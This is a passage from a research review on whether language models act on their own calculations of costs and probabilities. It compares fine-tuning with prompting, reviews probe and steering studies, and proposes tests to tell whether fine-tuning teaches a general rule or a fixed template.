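The experiment by Schmied and colleagues shows that correct written reasoning doesn't guarantee the matching action, but it probably overstates the problem for stated costs. When the model had to try every button once at the start, its results came close to the algorithm's, so its main weakness may have been that it tried too few buttons. In the experiment by Yamin and colleagues, the stronger models rarely contradicted their own probabilities once the prompt made them calculate. For those models, getting them to calculate seems harder than getting them to act on the result.

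In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure inside gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations. Using activations from before the model had reasoned, the probes classified with perfect accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open, even in situations that were not in their training data.

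The model didn't always use this information when it moved. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way. To measure the problem more generally, they inferred a value for each position from the model's moves, then calculated how much value it lost by not choosing the best move given the information the probes decoded. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it moved after reasoning. The probes became less accurate over the same interval, so the improvement didn't come from a clearer internal representation of the grid.

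These values are rough. The model of the agent's preferences predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate preference models before and after reasoning, so part of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may come from a better fit after reasoning.

Their interventions are easier to interpret. When they replaced the start of the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different situation, the model usually chose the move that matched the new reasoning. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice changed its preferred move in every case where its confidence in the original choice was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where its confidence was at least 95%. Editing the activations directly to steer the model towards a particular move worked far less often, succeeding 3.6% of the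 time, the same as a random edit of equal size.

The strong influence of the written text may help explain why a written calculation improves decisions about costs. This influence is also a risk, because a wrong sentence in the reasoning can also redirect the action. The grid world had no stated costs, so the experiment doesn't locate a cost or an expected value inside a model, but it does show what kind of evidence would be needed. A probe that could read the penalty from a model's activations would show only that the activations encode it. To show that the model uses the penalty, researchers would have to change its internal value without changing the prompt or the model's confidence, and see whether the model abstained more.

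## Does fine-tuning teach a rule for weighing costs or a template?

In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's test, fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct decisions from 78.8% to 100% at a cost ratio of 4. The model may have learned to weigh costs, or only to complete one kind of sentence about them, and either would produce a perfect score on that test. The difference would matter to a developer who rewords the prompt, adds a third option or leaves out a number.

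### Three readings of the same result

The fine-tuned model may have learned a rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. It made no errors on film ratings, which its training did not cover, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that it learned a general procedure instead of memorising decisions for particular datasets.

One interpretation is that the model could already multiply an error rate by a cost ratio, and fine-tuning made it do so every time. This fits Yamin and colleagues' finding that the model performed well without fine-tuning when given a step-by-step prompt.

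If fine-tuning teaches a template, the model learns to find two numbers in familiar places and copy them into a fixed sentence. It can calculate R(1 − p) and compare it with 1 without treating the result as a cost. The template also works for any subject because it uses no information about the subject.

The film test therefore counts against memorised cases but not against a template. The film prompts had the same kind of accuracy signal, the same six cost ratios and the same two options as the training prompts. The wordings were probably familiar too, since training used four and the test three. (The only error that the text reports came where R(1 − p) was exactly 1, so both options had the same expected cost.)

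The rule and template explanations overlap, because a template that multiplies the right numbers is a correct rule for every prompt it fits. They predict different results when the prompt changes.

| Change | General rule | Existing arithmetic, used reliably | Template | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cost ratio, same wording | Works | Works | Works | Only with stated confidence thresholds |
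| New subject, same wording | Works | Works | Works | Yes, and it worked |
| Costs described only in words | Works if the model can judge their size | Works if the model first turns them into numbers | Fails or invents a ratio | No |
| More than two actions | Picks the cheapest | Works if the prompt asks for each expected cost | Ignores the extra action | No |
| Probability missing | Estimates it from the case or reports that it is missing | Does what the untrained model would do | Fills in a typical number | Yes, and the model invented a number |
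| Formula added to the untrained model's prompt | Training stays well ahead | Most of the gap closes | Most of the gap closes, and the prompt may win on unfamiliar wording | Yes, on a related task |

Testing new cost ratios, which is the most obvious gap, would show little about a model that writes out the calculation. With R = 3 and an accuracy of 70%, the model only has to copy the 3 and multiply it by the error rate, 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

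Even a model that writes nothing down could handle new ratios without a rule. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model to accept different settings for how much weight to give its most harmful responses. It also worked at settings between those used in training. They prove that the shortfall at such a setting is at most

ε + 2Lh,

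where ε is the largest shortfall at the trained settings, h is the widest gap between them, and L limits how fast performance can change with the setting. The bound relies on performance changing smoothly, so a model can do well between two trained settings by interpolating. This task was about avoiding harmful text, not choosing between costed actions, but the same could happen with cost ratios.

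Adding a third action would better test whether the model learned a rule or a template. Suppose the accuracy is 80% and R is 10, so acting costs 2 on average and escalating costs 1. Then add an automatic check that costs 0.2 and corrects three quarters of the mistakes, which lowers the error rate to 5%. Running the check before acting costs 0.2 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.7 on average, so it is the best choice. A model that only completes the template would still compare 2 with 1 and escalate.

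The missing-probability test favours the template reading, since the model filled in a typical figure when no probability was given. The test isn't conclusive, because a model that had learned a rule could also have estimated the probability poorly. One could check whether the invented figures were higher for cases that the model was more likely to get right, which would mean it was estimating something about the case.

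The results of adding the formula to the prompt support the arithmetic explanation for stronger models, which made few errors once Yamin and colleagues told them to calculate. On unfamiliar payoff descriptions, however, three of the six models did worse after training with reasoning than they had before training with the formula in the prompt. A general rule should be as reliable for choices about bets as for choices about insurance, so at least part of what those three models learned was tied to the form of the prompt.

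### When part of the prompt never changes

A model can learn to ignore any part of the prompt that stays the same throughout training. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the correct moves, using prompts that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". Then they changed the names, for example to the numbers 1 to 4.

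The fine-tuned model solved 98% of puzzles with the original names and none with the new ones. To find out why, the researchers kept the instruction to use numbers but scored the responses as if the original words were still correct. The success rate was 93%, so the model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction.

They then gave the moves different random names in each training example. The table shows the share of puzzles solved. The harder puzzles had a larger grid, a second box or both. The last column shows the results when the prompt asked for numbers but only answers in the original words counted.

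| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed moves | Harder puzzles | Original words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98% | 0% | 19–64% | 93% |
| Moves only, varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 9–53% | 0% |
| With reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28–57% | 3% |
| With reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97–100% | 40–74% | 0% |
| RL after brief fine-tuning | 90% | 55–76% | 10–36% | 0% |

Varying the names made the model read them, but only reasoning helped it with two boxes. (All these figures are somewhat flattering, because Lin and colleagues chose each model's best training checkpoint by its average score on the same tests.)

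A second task in the same paper is closer to a decision with a stated cost, because a number in the instructions changes the right answer. The model had to combine four playing cards to make 24, and jacks, queens and kings always counted as 10 in training. When the prompt changed their value to 5 or 7, Llama-3.1-8B solved none of the problems after training on answers alone, but 91% to 93% after training that included written-out reasoning steps.

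In *Act or Escalate?*, the cost ratio varied, so the model had to read it. But the accuracy signal was always present, there were always two options, and the product was always compared with 1. The Sokoban results suggest that the model will make mistakes when one of these fixed parts changes, and it did when the accuracy signal was missing.

A similar test could change the threshold. The prompt could say that the reviewers are busy, so escalating costs twice as much as usual and the model should escalate only if the product is above 2. With an accuracy of 85% and R at 10, the product is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. The model should then act, but a model following its training template would escalate because 1.5 is above the usual threshold of 1.

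### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

Fine-tuning sometimes generalises at least as well as prompting. Studies that give a model the same examples through prompting and through fine-tuning have reached different conclusions, partly because they test different kinds of learning.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Some of it linked fictional celebrities to descriptions, always with the name first. When asked for the name that matched a description, the model was almost always right with the information in the prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, which had made the facts available only from name to description.

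Another test used an invented mathematical procedure, which is closer to a decision rule. It turned 2^x into x^2, for example, and had further rules for combining expressions. With few examples, the model did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding examples improved the fine-tuned results but barely changed the prompted ones.

The model handled new combinations of familiar expressions about as well as new examples of the combinations it had seen. This suggests that models can do more than repeat whole patterns. But Lampinen and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory, and they scored responses by their overlap with the correct text, so a partly wrong expression could still score well.

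Ghosh, Das and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial languages with exact grammars in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 1,024 example strings. A model passed if it gave valid new strings a higher probability than slightly altered, invalid ones.

Fine-tuning usually did better than prompting on the language used in the examples. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both worked only when the new language was similar to the one in the examples. Prompting's results depended much more on the choice of model and on the symbols in the language.

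These experiments are only indirect evidence about escalation because they involve no costs or probabilities of being right. Their prompts also contained examples, whereas most prompts about costs contain a number or an instruction. The experiments do show that neither prompting nor fine-tuning guarantees a general rule.

### Does reasoning training change what the model learns?

Yamin and colleagues found an advantage for training with reasoning. The model may have learned a better rule, or it may just have been able to calculate more during the test.

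Lampinen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with their invented procedure. They added a short sentence to each training response, naming the types of expression in the problem. With eight training examples, this improved the results when the sentence came before the answer, but not when it came after. The model saw the same information in training either way, so the benefit may have come from having the sentence available when it produced the answer. They caution that the sentence also made less sense after the answer.

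One could test the same question on the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B by making it decide immediately, without writing out the calculation. If its accuracy fell to the untrained model's level, most of what it learned would depend on the written steps. If its accuracy stayed near 100%, the training would also have changed how the model decides internally. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju don't report this test.

Reasoning examples also differ in quality. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 fit their training examples more closely than models trained on reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, but did worse on new reasoning problems. Removing examples that often branched into alternative approaches improved generalisation. These were general reasoning tasks, but the result is a reason for caution about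 fixed templates. Templates are easy to match, so a near-perfect fit to the training responses is weak evidence that a model can apply the method elsewhere.

Further training may also make a model more likely to act on its reasoning. *PaperGuide* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model, trained to read research papers, on a version of the button game that Schmied and colleagues used. When the model correctly calculated which of three options was right, it chose that option 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The improvement is modest, since choosing at random would be right 33% of the time, and the model's calculation was right in only 16.5% of steps. But the game does test the last step of a cost-sensitive decision, which is acting on a correct calculation.

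### Training on words and testing on amounts

If training on one form of prompt changes a model's choices on prompts of a very different form, a template can't explain the whole effect. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) provide a test in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on statements about risk, then tested them on gambles with stated amounts and probabilities.

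The study began with 400 fictional investors, for whom Llama chose between gambles and sure payments. A typical gamble paid $200 with a probability of 30% and $100 otherwise. The prompt gave the gamble's expected value of $130, and Llama accepted or rejected each of seven sure payments in its place. Llama described 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving but made almost the same choices for both groups, so the risk attitude it assigned to a person had little effect on the numerical choices it made for them.

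The training used direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. For an investor the model had classed as risk-seeking, the preferred response might describe the thrill of risky bets, while the rejected one might favour safer options. These pairs contained no amounts, probabilities or costs.

Liu, Yang and Tam fitted a standard model of human decisions to the choices, in which a gain of x is worth x^α and a loss of x is worth −λx^β. λ measures how heavily losses count, not the penalty for a wrong answer. They tested four new groups of investors, whose descriptions made them risk-seeking or risk-averse about gains and losses. All 24 changes in the fitted values of α, β and λ went in the expected direction.

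The direction alone overstates the effect because changes in β and λ can cancel each other out. The next table shows how much a $100 loss counts relative to a $100 gain, calculated from the average fitted values. A value of 1 means they count equally.

| Model and investor | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, risk-seeking | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Llama, risk-averse | 0.28 | 0.37 |
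| OLMo, risk-seeking | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, risk-averse | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training put Llama's two groups in the right order. Llama learned from statements without numbers and then made different choices about numbers, which a response template can't easily explain. Most likely, training got the model to use a judgement it could already make, which is similar to the arithmetic reading. But the effect was limited, since even the risk-averse investors gave a loss only about a third of the weight of an equal gain. OLMo barely changed at this amount.

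Liu, Yang and Tam trained a general attitude to risk, not decisions that change with a stated cost. They also didn't compare the training with a prompt that stated each investor's attitude to gains and losses.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, come closer to this comparison. They used choices between lotteries with stated probabilities and amounts, and determined the target choices with a mathematical function. Prompting strongly affected general attitudes. On a questionnaire where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 42 when prompts encouraged risk and 15 when they encouraged caution. But they conclude that prompting couldn't set a preference precisely, that examples in the prompt gave unstable results, and that further training was the most reliable method. Each training set used a single target function, much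 like the fixed penalties in the reinforcement learning experiments, so a model could learn one preference without learning to change it on request.

### A gap in behaviour doesn't show a missing representation

If a stated cost affects a model's decisions only after fine-tuning, the model may have had no internal representation of the cost before training, or it may have had one that didn't influence its decisions until training connected the two. Both cases would produce the same gap between prompting and fine-tuning.

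Llama's choices for the fictional investors are a behavioural example of a model not using a judgement it could make. There is also evidence that untrained models can be sensitive to amounts. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued gambles at about 5% below their expected value when that value was $10, and about 15% below it at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also became more cautious as the stakes rose. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to neutral at every scale. These results make it unlikely that the four larger models process amounts only as a general warning, though they don't show that those models would derive the right threshold from a penalty.

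*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes probes that use a model's internal activations to predict how much the model values an outcome. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

Information that researchers can read from a model's activations may still have no effect on what the model does. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether a gambling loss is final or still on paper, a distinction that affects how much risk people take afterwards. A probe could detect this distinction in Gemma's activations, even with prompts it hadn't been trained on. But pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found didn't reliably change Gemma's choices. This doesn't prove that the information has no effect, because the model might use it in a form that this direction doesn't capture.

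### Tests that would tell the readings apart

The simplest control would be to train a second copy of the model on a wrong rule, for example to escalate only if the product is above 2. This copy would get the same subjects, response format and number of examples. If it applied its wrong rule to film ratings as reliably as the original applied the right one, the original's success there would show only that it had learned to follow a procedure. If the right rule took fewer examples to learn or carried over better to new wordings, the training probably built on something the model already had.

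Another control would keep the prompt's layout and change its content. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses this control to test whether models trained on human choices rely only on the recurring arrangement of the text. One could replace the cost ratio with a meaningless word, move it to another sentence, or add an irrelevant percentage, such as the applicant's debt ratio, next to the accuracy. If the model copies the irrelevant percentage, it has learned where numbers usually appear.

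*STOCKTAKE* (2026) compares agents with an ideal decision-maker that has only the information they have. If the ideal decision-maker had more, the gap between it and an agent would reflect both information the agent lacked and information it had but didn't use. For cost-sensitive decisions, the equivalent is to compare the model's choice with the best choice given its own probability estimate, measured before the prompt mentions any cost.

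Internal tests should look for the threshold or the product R(1 − p), because a probe that finds R may only be detecting a number from the prompt. The probe also needs controls. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two: training a probe on random labels to see how much it can memorise, and removing the direction it found to see whether the model's performance changes. In *Why2Speak*, a probe for types of intervention still scored about 0.29 after the researchers shuffled the labels, so a score had to exceed 0.29 to beat chance.

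The most direct test would replace the model's internal representation of one cost ratio with that of another and leave the text and the probability unchanged. If the ratios were 4 and 10, the replacement should affect only some cases.

| Accuracy | Correct decision at R = 4 | Correct decision at R = 10 | Effect of swapping the ratios internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Escalate | Escalate | None |
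| 80% | Act | Escalate | The decision switches |
| 95% | Act | Act | None |

If the swap changed decisions at all three accuracies, researchers would have found a general tendency to escalate rather than a representation of cost. They should run the test before and after fine-tuning, first on immediate decisions and then on decisions with written reasoning.

If a probe can read the threshold before training but the swap works only afterwards, training connected an existing representation to the decision. If neither works before training and both work afterwards, training probably created the representation, although the earlier probe may have missed it. If the model writes out its calculation, the swap may have no effect unless the product it wrote is changed too. The cost then reaches the decision through the text, as both the arithmetic and template readings predict, so separating them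 would require a prompt with a third action or a new comparison.
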